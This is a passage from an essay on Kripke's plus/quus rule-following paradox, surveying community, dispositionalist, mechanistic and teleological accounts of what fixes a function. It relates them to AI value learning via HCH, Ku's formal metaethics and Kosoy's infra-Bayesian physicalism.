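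On this view, Ana means addition because she learned to add among people who add, and those who share the practice can hear what she means without inferring it from her behaviour. Understanding her is also different from predicting her answers. Someone who understands Ana knows what she will answer if she follows her rule, but she may still get the next sum wrong.

McDowell does not explain in more basic terms what makes a practice one of addition and not quaddition, and he thinks it is a mistake to demand such an explanation. Verheggen describes early critics who likewise accused Kripke of ignoring Wittgenstein's attempt to dissolve the paradox, and later philosophers who took up Kripke's problem whether or not it was Wittgenstein's. In *Wittgenstein on Accord*, Zalabardo (2003) argues that neither Kripke nor McDowell reads Wittgenstein satisfactorily. McDowell's view is discouraging for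 AI developers, because a learning system starts from records of behaviour, and he denies that meaning can be recovered from behaviour described in an outsider's terms.

### How rule-following could begin

In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, Pettit (2023) tries to explain how creatures could come to follow rules. He imagines "humanoids" who are like us except that they do not yet follow rules, and asks whether practices known to be common among humans would lead them to start.

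The humanoids can already respond to patterns, as a pigeon does when it learns to peck at triangular doors whatever their colour. But the pigeon cannot think about triangularity itself, or try to judge it correctly. Pettit argues that acting together lets the humanoids think about a pattern itself and try to judge it correctly. Two humanoids who set out to find a certain kind of plant have to think about the kind as well as the particular plants in front of them, and each has to assume that the other has the same kind in mind. Young children do something similar when they protest that a partner isn't playing a game properly.

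Teaching adds the possibility of error. When a teacher and a learner disagree about whether a plant belongs to the kind, they assume that at least one of them is wrong. They now share a standard that either of them can fail to meet, so Pettit concludes that the rules they follow are real.

Pettit offers the new version partly as a reply to Miller, who had suggested that the earlier account was circular because it presupposed the rule-following it was meant to explain. The first step of the new account still seems to have a difficulty. Training a pigeon to respond to triangles also trains it to respond to many quus-like patterns that differ from triangles only in cases no pigeon will ever meet. If two humanoids share one of those patterns, they will never disagree, so nothing will prompt them to look for a mistake. Pettit explains how creatures could come to treat answers as right or wrong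 more convincingly than he explains which function their answers belong to.

### What a record of answers leaves out

If correction by other people helps to fix the rule, Ana's notebook is missing part of what fixes it, and adding more sums would not supply that part. The notebook contains her answers but not the customers' complaints, the arguments over the bill or the totals she took back. It also cannot contain corrections that nobody has made yet.

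Barman and colleagues draw this contrast for language models. Speakers belong to a continuing practice in which others can correct them, while a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, which Barman and colleagues call "a frozen record" of past verdicts on a set list of cases. They add that the practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't reveal what ability produces them. They recommend testing for two such abilities, abstraction (forming a general function from particular cases) and recursion (repeating a procedure reliably as the inputs grow). Their tests use tasks whose right answers they can specify independently, such as arithmetic, which leaves open how to test judgments for which people are the only standard.

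Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024) apply Wittgenstein to alignment more broadly. They define alignment as matching performance rather than inner values. In their view, the words of an instruction never fully determine how to carry it out, and people can cooperate because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture. Clearer instructions help only up to a point. A machine told to store oranges as efficiently as possible may squeeze them, and after an exception is added for squeezing, others will be needed.

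Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya recommend training that connects commands with how people carry them out in many contexts, and with those people's backgrounds. A system could watch people who already understand one another. Trainers could tell it whether a result is satisfactory without explaining why, which resembles learning from human ratings with information about the rater added. Developers could also build different systems for different groups. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya have not tested these methods, and they accept that none of them settles what to do in a truly new situation. In their example, a chess player with one minute to move knocks over some pieces and spends part of the minute putting them back, and the rules do not specify whether that time counts.

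They think people can improvise in cases nobody planned for but machines cannot, because machines process symbols mechanically and need all the relevant guidance in advance. This describes current language models poorly, since they can weigh considerations in such cases and change their answer when a user objects. A better reason for caution is that the model's answer does not settle the matter until the players or the arbiter accept it.

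Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that when people talk with a language model, only the people enforce correctness and bear responsibility. In his view, no test of behaviour could show that a model has joined the practice, because joining means being open to challenge and sanction, which depends on position rather than ability. He therefore describes alignment as "constraint engineering within human institutions", though he leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. If he is right, tests of abstraction and recursion can measure something useful, but they cannot show that a model follows rules in his sense.

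"Frozen" describes a system during a single test better than it describes a product over its lifetime. Developers use complaints and ratings to train the next version, so a kind of correction continues. But the people who complain may not be the people whose judgments the system first learned, and they can't correct answers that no one can assess.

The community view also raises a problem for HCH, in which a person consults copies of themselves. If Ana asks a thousand copies to check a sum, they share her habits, including her systematic mistakes. Wittgenstein compared a similar kind of self-checking to buying several copies of the morning paper to confirm that its reports are true. A real check would need other people who could disagree with Ana, but then HCH would no longer be an extension of her judgment alone.

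### Whose practice counts

Kripke's test compares a speaker with "us", so when two communities differ, each can find the other deviant. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya cite the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a collision. People broadly agreed on sparing humans over animals, but countries in a "Southern" cluster showed a stronger preference for sparing women than the others did.

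When communities disagree, developers could pool everyone's answers, build a separate system for each group, or build one system that adapts to its user. Agreement within each community cannot justify choosing one of these options over the others. Building separate systems would also require developers to decide where each group begins and ends. Ana belongs to a town, a trade and a family, and the members of each may disagree among themselves.

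Dissent within one community is harder still. Imagine a woman in a slave-owning society who calls slavery cruel when her neighbours do not. Kripke's test would probably count her as meaning cruelty by the word, because she and her neighbours agree about simpler cases. But it gives no reason to think that she is right about slavery and they are wrong, and if correctness were simply agreement, she would be wrong. To side with her, we have to decide which of the community's dispositions to trust on some basis other than how many people share them. Boghossian points out that once we do this, we have no obvious reason not to select among one person's dispositions directly, without bringing in the community.

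## The view that a person's dispositions fix the function

If some fact about Ana alone makes 125 the right answer, the obvious candidate is her disposition to give that answer. Nobody had ever asked her for 68 + 57, but if someone had, she would have said 125. She may have had this disposition all along, just as a glass can be fragile even if it never breaks.

Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, shows the appeal of this idea with an invented colour word, "karatakai", which speakers use for the colour of a certain ripe fruit. When they meet a shade they have never seen, their past use doesn't settle whether the word covers it. But they are already disposed to apply the word to that shade or to withhold it, and this disposition seems to settle the question.

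Simple dispositionalism turns the idea into a definition. In the version that Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, takes from Kripke, it comes to this:

Ana means addition by "+" if and only if, for all numbers x and y, she is disposed to answer "x + y" with the sum of x and y.

This view rules out the original quus, because someone who meant quaddition would be disposed to answer 5. It would also suit AI developers, because asking people more questions would then be the right way to find out which function they compute.

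Dispositionalists can hold the view in stronger or weaker forms. In the strongest, "Ana means addition" is synonymous with a statement about her dispositions. In a weaker form, meaning is identical to a disposition, but this is a discovery, like the chemists' discovery that water is H2O. The weakest form is only the claim that two people cannot differ in what they mean without differing in some disposition. Scott Soames objected that Kripke's arguments work only against the strong forms. Boghossian replies that one of those arguments, the finitude problem, defeats even the weakest.

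### Numbers nobody can take in

Ana could read about 2.5 billion digits in eighty years at one digit a second. If she were asked to add two numbers with three billion digits each, she would give up or die before she finished reading them. Boghossian calls such numbers inaccessible. People can write some enormous numbers briefly using powers, but he points out that Ana would have to learn powers from a definition whose terms already had a meaning. He adds that even with powers there is a limit to what she can compute.

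Kripke's redefined quaddition gives 5 only when one of the numbers is inaccessible. Taken strictly, simple dispositionalism implies that Ana doesn't mean addition, because she is not disposed to give the sum of every pair. She doesn't mean the redefined quaddition either, because she is not disposed to answer 5 when a number is inaccessible. If we relax the definition to require the right answer only where she is disposed to give some answer, she meets the condition for both functions, so her dispositions don't determine which one she means.

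Guardo notes that Ana could have infinitely many dispositions and still have none for most sums, so the trouble is not that she has only finitely many. The trouble can also arise with small numbers. Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, observes that two numbers between 1 and 2 can have decimals too long for anyone to add.

Words outside mathematics also have unlimited applications. There are finitely many dogs, but Boghossian argues that the meaning of "dog" settles which merely possible animals would count as dogs. He leaves open whether the finitude argument succeeds for such words.

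### Blackburn's glass

Blackburn replied that finite things commonly have unlimited dispositions. A glass could break at infinitely many places and times, and under infinitely many different blows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with a glass on Alpha Centauri. No ordinary glass would survive the journey, but it makes sense to say that this one would break if something hit it there. Blackburn thinks that, in the same way, the answer Ana would accept for an inaccessible sum is the one she would reach by "reiterating procedures" she is already disposed to use.

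The procedure Ana uses is column addition. Here she adds 4,768 and 2,357, starting from the right:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Ana writes | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 6 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 and 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 7,125. In each column Ana sees two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so she can face only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 situations, and she is disposed to handle them all. On Blackburn's view, the right answer to a sum with three billion columns is whatever she would get if she kept adding column by column in the same way.

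The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure already means following a rule, and rule-following is what dispositions were supposed to explain. Everything Ana has done fits both "add the digits and carry" and "add the digits and carry for the first 2.5 billion columns, then cross everything out and write 5". Continuing in the same way means something different under each instruction, so Blackburn can't appeal to it without saying which one Ana is following.

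### A larger brain would not be Ana's

Boghossian accepts that a finite thing can have unlimited dispositions, but not that a person therefore has an unlimited disposition to add. A glass taken to Alpha Centauri is still the same kind of object, but to finish the long sum Ana would need a longer life and a better memory, and for some numbers she might need a brain the size of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that with a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to become world champion.

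Kripke had objected more cautiously that nobody knows what would happen if someone stuffed extra matter into a person's brain. The person, he said, might go insane or follow a quus-like rule. Boghossian thinks this shows only that nobody can yet assert that the person would add. His own objection applies even if the enlarged Ana would add perfectly. A Volkswagen Golf isn't disposed to overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley just because it would if it had a Ferrari's power. We may ask what Ana would say when rested and in a quiet room, because those conditions leave her abilities as they are, but if we ask what she would say with much greater abilities, we are asking about a different thinker.

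C. B. Martin and John Heil tried to avoid the question of what Ana would do by pointing out that a disposition can exist even if it would never show itself. Packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking, and David Lewis imagines a sorcerer who would make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anyone dropped it. Perhaps Ana is likewise disposed to add numbers of every size, and her short life merely keeps the disposition from showing. Boghossian adopts Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird's reply that the sorcerer and the packing are separate from the glass, while Ana's limits belong to the mind whose dispositions are in question.

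### Warren's composed dispositions

Jared Warren's 2020 paper *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* offers a way to account for the long sums without imagining a person with a larger brain. As Guardo reports it, Warren distinguishes three kinds of disposition. A simple disposition produces an answer directly, as when Ana hears "2 + 3" and says 5. A complex disposition produces it through intermediate steps, as in the four-column sum. When a sum is too long for her to finish, she has neither, but she may still have a composite disposition, which means that she is disposed to carry out each step and that the steps, linked together, would produce the answer.

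Ana can't work through the sum with three billion columns, but if someone sat her down at column two billion and told her the carry, she would write the right digit without needing extra memory or a longer life. This restores much of Blackburn's analogy, since moving Ana to a distant column changes her no more than moving the glass to a distant star changes the glass.

It also weakens the objection that "repeat the same step" assumes a rule. We can describe each of the 200 situations by the marks Ana sees and the marks she writes, without mentioning what she means by them. We can describe how she gets from one step to the next in the same way: whenever she finishes a column and sees more digits to the left, she moves on to them. A sceptic who claims that her procedure changes at column two billion is then wrong about what she would do there.

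But Ana also has other dispositions that affect long sums: she gets tired, loses her place, and will eventually die. If we combine these with her column steps, the result is an unfinished sum. To get addition, we have to include the steps and leave out the tiredness. We can't justify this by saying that tiredness interferes with adding, because whether she is adding is the question. So we rely on the assumption about her rule when we choose which dispositions to combine, even if we don't rely on it when we describe a single step.

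Guardo also objects that saying Ana has a composite disposition is just saying that she has all the small ones. He compares this to buying bricks instead of a house. Her small dispositions could make up a disposition to finish the long sum, but they don't.

### Answers that need no complete calculation

Jackman finds dispositions that apply more directly to inaccessible numbers. If someone shows Ana an enormous number that ends in 7 and asks her to add 1, she will change the 7 to an 8 and leave the other digits alone without reading them. If someone shows her two inaccessible numbers with 5 written underneath as their sum, she will say there has been a mistake. Ana actually has both dispositions, and the second is enough to rule out the redefined quaddition.

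Jackman uses this against another of Boghossian's arguments. If matching addition on all accessible numbers is enough for meaning addition, then anyone who meant the redefined quaddition would count as meaning addition, because the two functions agree on those numbers. No human could then mean quaddition by a basic symbol, and Boghossian finds it hard to see why that should be impossible. Jackman replies that someone who meant quaddition would have a reason to check how big a number was before answering, while Ana feels no need to. The two would therefore differ in a disposition, even though they gave the same answer to every sum they could finish.

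This doesn't exclude every rival. Jackman admits that some functions are harder to rule out, such as one whose result differs from the sum in only one digit when both numbers are inaccessible. Ana would not notice the wrong digit at a glance. She might notice it if someone showed her the column it is in, because to find the carry she usually has to look back only a few columns, to the nearest pair of digits that do not add up to 9. But a sum can contain a run of pairs that do add up to 9 that is too long for her to read, and then she can't work out the next digit from any part of the sum she can take in.

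Jackman thinks a little indeterminacy at this distance would be much less shocking than Kripke's original claim. Nobody expects our use of "table" to settle exactly how many atoms a table can lose before it stops being one. He grants that the same vagueness is more troubling for "plus", which seems to have an exact meaning, but he expects dispositions to fix the meaning of "plus" better than they fix the meaning of "red".

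### Why these dispositions and not others?

Suppose that Warren or Jackman succeeds, and that some set of Ana's dispositions matches addition for every pair of numbers. She may also be disposed to answer 115 if someone asks her for 68 + 57 when she is drunk. She has that disposition even while sober, just as a person can be disposed both to agree to a polite request and to refuse the same request when it is rude. Guardo asks why the sober disposition, rather than the drunken one, fixes what she means by "+". He calls this the privilege argument, and builds it from brief remarks by Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi.

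The finitude problem and the error problem (people are disposed to make mistakes) are reasons to think that dispositionalism picks out the wrong function, but the privilege argument applies even if it picks out the right one. When neuroscientists say that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex, they can cite evidence from brain scans and from patients with injuries, and they have at least a rough idea of how the storage works. Guardo wants something similar from dispositionalists. If they say that certain dispositions make up Ana's meaning addition, they should explain what about those dispositions makes 125 correct. By "correct" he means only what she ought to say if she wants to tell the truth.

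With long sums, we can't avoid the choice. Suppose Ana takes three seconds over each column and slips once in a thousand columns. She could finish a sum with 10,000 columns in a little over eight hours. But if her slips are independent, her chance of making none is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. So she is actually disposed to get this sum wrong, while her composite disposition, if we build it from the steps she usually gets right, gives the correct total. Guardo thinks that, other things being equal, the complex disposition should count for more, because it is the one that would produce an answer.

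He considers three ways to justify the choice:

- **The privileged dispositions give the right answers.** This is circular, because 125 is the right answer only if "+" means addition, and the dispositions were supposed to explain why it does.
- **They are the ones Ana would show in ideal conditions.** If the conditions include a bigger brain, the disposition isn't hers. Guardo compares her to a diamond cup that would break if someone first gave it the structure of ordinary glass. If they include only a long life and plenty of paper, the disposition is hers, but paper won't cure a fixed habit of forgetting to carry. A dispositionalist could look for conditions that avoid both problems, but would then have to say why those conditions matter, and "because they produce addition" is circular again.
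- **They are the ones people show in the conditions in which they usually speak.** Guardo doubts that being usual could make an answer correct. Ordinary conditions also don't get Ana through the long sums, so the dispositionalist must bring back composite dispositions and explain why they outrank complex ones.

The second of these possibilities bears on Christiano's 2012 formalization, which gives a simulated person unlimited time and an unlimited computer. If the computer is like the paper, it changes only the person's circumstances, but if years of working with it change how the person thinks, it is more like the bigger brain.

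### Replies to the privilege argument

A reviewer of Guardo's paper suggested that Warren could first explain reference by dispositions, and then explain separately why people ought to answer 125. Similarly, physicists explain heat as the motion of molecules, and explaining why nobody should put a hand in boiling water takes further facts about skin and pain. Guardo answers that the two tasks can't be separated in the case of reference, because "+" referring to addition consists in some answers being correct and others incorrect.

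A dispositionalist could resist this by borrowing a point from Boghossian, who is not a dispositionalist. He says that using a word incorrectly may just mean applying it to something outside its extension, with no "ought" involved. Dispositionalists would then not have to explain how dispositions create obligations, but they would still have to explain why Ana's sober dispositions settle the extension and her drunken ones do not.

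Jackman replies that dispositionalists should never have picked out a special set of dispositions. On his view, all of Ana's uses and dispositions have some claim to be correct, and her meaning is whatever makes the best sense of them together. If she calls a badly lit raccoon a "cat", this is a mistake because it conflicts with more firmly rooted dispositions, such as her disposition to call the same animal a "raccoon" when she gets closer. Her answer of 115 when drunk would be a mistake for the same reason, because it conflicts with her many other dispositions about carrying, counting and checking.

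This is a better account of how people actually identify mistakes than any list of ideal conditions. But it still requires choosing how to measure which interpretation makes the best sense. Jackman mentions making as many of a person's beliefs true as possible, making the person as rational as possible, and making the person as psychologically typical as possible. These measures could favour different functions. He thinks the sceptic can't demand a finished theory before accepting that dispositions matter, which is reasonable if the aim is to defend ordinary confidence that we mean plus.

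Jackman's approach may also have to assume that people hold sentences true, which already involves meaning. Guardo argues only against theories that reduce meaning to something else, so a non-reductive version of Jackman's view could escape his argument. That version would explain what Ana means by "+" partly in terms of other things she means and believes.

One could also say it is a basic fact, with no further explanation, that certain dispositions go with meaning addition. Boghossian agrees that explanations stop somewhere, but doesn't think this makes every such claim plausible. When a photographer tells someone "Stand over there!", it is hard to believe that the photographer's psychology fixes the exact boundary of the permitted area. Boghossian thinks it is just as hard to believe that a person's dispositions fix one function for the inaccessible numbers when those dispositions don't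 extend that far.

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, sides with Guardo. He suggests that dispositionalists go wrong by looking for conditions in which a speaker reliably keeps to what a word means, as if the meaning were already settled, when they should be explaining what settles it. He contrasts their approach with the view that a speaker is correct when others agree, which he says has its own faults but at least provides a standard separate from the speaker's dispositions.

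An AI developer who wants a useful system can avoid part of this dispute by choosing to copy what Ana says when she is sober and rested, without claiming that those answers determine what she means. The developer still needs a reason to prefer those answers. For arithmetic, the developer can check that they are more accurate. For questions about what is kind or wise, the developer has to judge in which state Ana answers better, and so relies on some human judgment before the system has learned any.

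### Composed dispositions and a tree of people

A composite disposition closely resembles HCH, the scheme in which a person consults copies of themselves, though Guardo, Boghossian and Jackman do not discuss HCH. Both combine small steps that a person could take into an answer that the person could never reach alone.

A tree of Anas could add the two numbers with three billion digits. Each copy splits its stretch of the numbers in half and asks for the right half's sum and two versions of the left half's sum, one with a carry coming in and one without. It then keeps the version that matches the carry from the right half. Thirty-two levels of halving are enough to get down to single columns. No copy could read or write the whole answer, so the copies would have to pass each other references to stretches of digits instead of the digits themselves. But none of them would need a bigger brain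 or a longer life, which answers Boghossian's objection as far as the tree is concerned.

Guardo's point about bricks is also less of a problem for the tree. The tree's designers specify how one copy's reply reaches another, so they supply the connections between steps that Ana's dispositions leave out. They don't have to claim that Ana herself was disposed to give the total. For the same reason, a correct total from the tree is no evidence that Ana meant addition all along. It shows that her small steps produce sums when someone connects them this way.

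The designers also face the choice that Guardo poses to dispositionalists. A philosopher can combine only the steps Ana usually gets right, but a tree's output depends on the steps its copies actually take. If the copies slip once in a thousand columns, three billion columns will produce about three million slips. The designers can reduce the errors by making every copy well rested or by having copies check each other, though checking will not remove mistakes that all the copies share.

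Addition is unusually well suited to this treatment, because 200 small responses settle every sum, and a mathematician can prove that joining them gives the right total. Boghossian questions a related proposal, which separates a person's rule from their limited capacity to take in the inputs, because he finds it unclear what the two parts would be for concepts such as "water" or "ought". The same doubt applies to trees. Ana might find each page of a plan sensible and still think the whole plan foolish. If the plan is short, we can ask her to read all of it and compare her verdict with the tree's. If it is too long for her to read, she has no verdict on the whole plan to compare with the tree's.

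## The view that the brain's mechanism or purpose fixes the function

Two people can give the same answers by different steps, as Ana does with her columns and Ben with his beads. So if Ana's dispositions do not settle which function she computes, the steps inside her head might. Suppose one part of her brain adds digits, another holds the carry, and nothing in her brain checks whether a number has reached some limit. That seems to be a good reason to say that she adds and merely runs out of time on very long sums. Kripke rejected this reply even for a machine built to do arithmetic, the case that seems to favour it most.

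### Kripke on machines

Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out the argument using a transcript of a lecture Kripke gave in Austria in 1984. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. In the computational version, a person multiplies in their head because their brain runs a multiplication program. A mechanical calculator can run the same program with gears, and an electronic one with pulses.

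The program is abstract and covers every pair of numbers, but every device is finite. A device with fixed memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them digit by digit, because it only has to remember the carry, but no such device can multiply numbers of every length. Real devices also make occasional errors and eventually break. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product for numbers below some limit N, and 0 otherwise. He suggests that N be a power of ten greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, but encryption software multiplies larger numbers every day, so N would have to be greater still. What makes a calculator a multiplier and not a nultiplier?

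The obvious answer is that it would give the product if it did not malfunction. Kripke responds, in what Burgess considers the most important point in the lecture, that whether an object is malfunctioning is not a physical property, because it depends on what the object is supposed to do. A calculator that gives 0 above N is a faulty multiplier and a perfect nultiplier. People rarely notice this, because they know what the calculator's designers intended. If the same object had fallen from the sky, we could not tell from its gears alone which program it was failing or succeeding to run. No human designed the brain, so we can't appeal to a designer's intentions.

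Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a small addition to the standard account of computing would answer Kripke without circularity. His example, as Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, retells it, is a wire that carries voltage pulses. If n pulses go in at one end, n pulses come out at the other, so the wire computes the identity function, which pairs each number with itself. On Stabler's definition, a system computes a function f if we can read its inputs and outputs as numbers in such a way that

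Out(output) = f(In(input))

and physical laws guarantee this match in certain circumstances, provided that the system meets "conditions of normal operation" for long enough. The proviso allows a finite wire to compute an infinite function.

Jeff Buechner defended Kripke in a 2011 essay, *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, which draws on recordings of Kripke's unpublished talks. Buechner objects that nobody can say what normal operation is without first deciding which function the wire computes. Suppose the wire carries up to ten pulses and gives no output for more. Ramos-Díaz invents "quidentity", a function that returns small numbers unchanged and gives 0 for large ones. Giving no output for eleven pulses is a fault if the wire is an identity device, but normal if it is a quidentity device, in which case eleven pulses at the far end would be the fault.

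Stabler could try to list the normal conditions in purely physical terms, such as a temperature range and an unbroken length of copper, so that the definition no longer mentions the function. But a wire that meets all those conditions may still carry only ten pulses. To make it carry more, we would have to improve the wire, which resembles giving Ana a bigger brain. We would also need a reason to choose this list over one that yields a different function. Guardo raised the same difficulty for dispositions.

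Ramos-Díaz draws a much bolder conclusion, that the human capacity for mathematics is not purely physical. He argues that nothing purely physical can follow a definite mathematical rule, and that people plainly do follow such rules. He thinks it is self-defeating to deny that people follow definite rules, because any argument for the denial would rely on rules of logic. But the rules used in an argument have to be definite only for the steps people actually take. Someone could accept that our rules are definite for those steps and still doubt that any fact about us settles the answers for numbers too large for anyone to take in.

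Buechner's later paper *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018) applies the argument to ordinary computers. Buechner asks which users have the authority to stipulate what a computer computes, if stipulation settles the matter, and leaves the question open. The question is even harder for a language model, because its developers wrote the training program but not the procedures that the model learned.

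### Could a rock run any program?

In an appendix to a 1988 book, Hilary Putnam argued that mechanism does even less to fix the function than Kripke thought. He offered a proof that every ordinary physical system open to its surroundings implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the proof and replies to it.

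An automaton that only switches between two states, A and B, goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A in seven steps. We can describe a rock as doing the same from 12:00 to 12:07. Its surroundings keep affecting it in slightly different ways, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. We can call its condition in the first minute s1, in the second s2, and so on. If we then define "a" as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "b" as being in s2, s4 or s6, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, so under these labels it has run the automaton. We can write labels like these for any other sequence of states.

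Chalmers objects that the labels fit only what happened. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that has no label. A system that really runs the automaton must go from A to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. It must also have the right transitions for states that did not come up, so if the automaton has a rule that C leads to D, the system would have gone to D if it had been in C.

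An automaton with inputs shows how much this requires. The automaton below adds two binary numbers from right to left, and its state records whether it is carrying a 1.

| State | Next two digits | Writes | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0 and 0 | 0 | No carry |
| No carry | 0 and 1 | 1 | No carry |
| No carry | 1 and 1 | 0 | Carry |
| Carry | 0 and 0 | 1 | No carry |
| Carry | 0 and 1 | 0 | Carry |
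| Carry | 1 and 1 | 1 | Carry |

To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the automaton writes 0, 0 and 1 from right to left, which gives 100, or 4. This sum uses only three of the six rows. Someone could label a rock afterwards to match those three, but a device that implements the automaton must be able to follow all six.

Chalmers found that his first repairs were not enough. Any system that contains a clock and a dial can implement every automaton without inputs. If the system also records its inputs, it can implement any automaton with inputs that gives the same outputs. He imagines one machine that always outputs zero and another that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs added, the first machine counts as an implementation of the second.

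Chalmers's solution is to require states with parts. Each part must occupy its own region of the system, and its next value must depend on the other parts as the program specifies. A fake could satisfy this only if every part recorded the whole previous state. A fake with three parts would then triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger. Chalmers left two problems open. His definition still admits these impossibly large fakes, and it may be too strict about regions, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

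Structured states help a little against Kripke, although Ramos-Díaz asserts that they do not and leaves the argument for another paper. An automaton that adds correctly for the first billion columns and then writes only 0s needs states that count the columns. A device with two states and nothing that could serve as a counter therefore does not implement this automaton, even though both give the same answers to every sum with fewer than a billion columns.

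But real gears wear down. Suppose a device's gears always fail after a billion columns, and it writes only 0s from then on. Wear is a physical state that increases lawfully with every column, so it can serve as the counter. The device implements the two-state adder until its gears fail if we leave wear out of the description, and the larger automaton if we include it. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata at once, and here both descriptions are true, so we can call the wear a defect only by saying what the device was for.

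### Using mechanism to find a person's values

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, June Ku uses this approach to design an AI that works out a person's values from their brain. Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains of the adults in it. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm, which is a description of it in terms of beliefs and preferences. The algorithm must match the brain's causal structure and describe the brain's behaviour as briefly as possible. It must also be charitable, presenting the person as coherent and as acting sensibly on what they believe and want.

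The AI then has to work out what the beliefs and preferences are about. It starts with sensations, which refer only to themselves, and builds more complex contents from them, such as "the cause of this sensation". To find what the person would rationally value, it considers many ways the person might develop and gives more weight to those that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value.

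In Christiano's 2012 formalization, the model of a person only had to be simple and fit the data. Ku's requirement about causal structure excludes more candidates. An algorithm that slides beads along a wire would not match what happens in Ana's brain, even if it predicted all her answers. But forgetting to carry is also a causal process in her brain, so an algorithm that treats every slip as part of her method could match her brain as well as one that treats her as adding and sometimes slipping. The AI would prefer the second algorithm because it may be shorter and makes her look more sensible.

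To apply charity, somebody has to define what counts as coherent and sensible, and decide how much worse a fit to accept for a more charitable interpretation. Ku makes these choices in published code, where anyone can inspect them, but they are still Ku's judgments rather than facts about the brain.

Nobody can run the design as written, because it assumes an infinitely powerful computer. It also uses the length of the shortest program that produces given data, which is impossible to compute in general, though Ku suggests using an approximation. Ku reported having automated tests for about 42 per cent of the design's procedures, mostly the easier ones.

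### Which computations does the universe run?

Kosoy and Appel (2021) propose another test for what a physical system computes in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They want an AI to describe the universe from the outside, as physicists do, and then find itself in that description. To do this, it has to know which programs the universe is running. Each of its hypotheses therefore combines beliefs about the physical world with beliefs about what every program outputs. In simple terms, the universe runs a program if the world would look different depending on what the program outputs (Kosoy, interviewed by Filan, 2022).

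Take a program that outputs either 0 or 1, and an AI that has no idea which. Let P0 be the probabilities of various physical events if the output is 0, and P1 the probabilities if it is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that

highest possible probability that the program is not running = 1 − d(P0, P1)

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P0 and P1 give to any one event. Suppose that a lamp shines green with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.3 if it is 1, and that nothing else depends on the program. Then d is 0.6, so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.4. If the lamp always showed the output, d would be 1, and the program would certainly be running.

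This gives a precise meaning to "the physical world runs this computation", but it is a poor way to tell plus from quus for three reasons. First, it works only for programs whose output the AI is unsure about. Kosoy notes that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. Second, the original definition can establish that some computations are running but cannot rule any out, because a closer look at the world could always reveal more. So it could never show that Ana's brain does not compute quaddition. Third, an AI that looks for itself in the universe knows which program to look for because it knows its own source code. Nobody has Ana's source code, and we are trying to find out which program she runs.

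Kosoy later designed an alignment scheme called PreDCA that depends on this theory, and described it as the most promising direction she knew of. In outline, the AI identifies the agents that led to its existence, picks out its user from among them, and tries to help that user. The original theory required an agent to prefer, roughly, that the universe run more computations. For such an agent, no world could be worse than an empty one, yet people can easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy acknowledged that she did not know how to model humans under this requirement. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions that remove it.

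### What the mechanism is for

The designers of Kripke's calculator determined its purpose, and some philosophers think evolution can do the same for the brain. Burgess disagrees. He says that the purpose of an artificial heart is to pump blood because its inventor intended that, but evolution has no intentions, so we can say only that a natural heart does pump blood.

Ruth Millikan defines purpose without appealing to intentions. On her view, a trait's purpose is whatever it did that explains why the ancestors who had it survived and reproduced. Hearts were passed on because they pumped blood, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, whatever anyone thinks about it. If this is right, Kripke was wrong to think that a thing without a designer cannot malfunction. *Grounding Normativity in Biology* (Pelland, 2019) defends Millikan's 1990 reply to Kripke.

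Millikan's main example is the male hoverfly, which flies to intercept anything that looks like a female. We could invent a "quoverfly" rule that fits every past flight but requires something different in other cases. Only the part this rule shares with the original rule explains how the fly's ancestors found mates, so Millikan leaves out the rest.

Evolution did not select people for their ability to add long columns of figures, so the theory needs a further step to apply to Ana. Millikan holds that evolution produced general ways of learning, and that these can give an individual new purposes, just as a circus poodle can learn to ride a tricycle. Pelland tries to work out the details for arithmetic. Infants and many animals have an approximate number system, which registers roughly how many things are present, and another system that tracks up to four objects. He argues that evolution fixed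 how these systems work, and that people build counting on them and then addition on counting. On this account, whether Ana was really "quounting" eventually depends on systems that she never chose and cannot reinterpret.

But neither system represents large numbers exactly. The approximate system becomes less precise as numbers grow, and the other represents nothing above four. Ana needs something else to get from "about this many" to exactly 125, and Pelland accepts that researchers have not settled how people do this. A quus-like rule could enter at that step.

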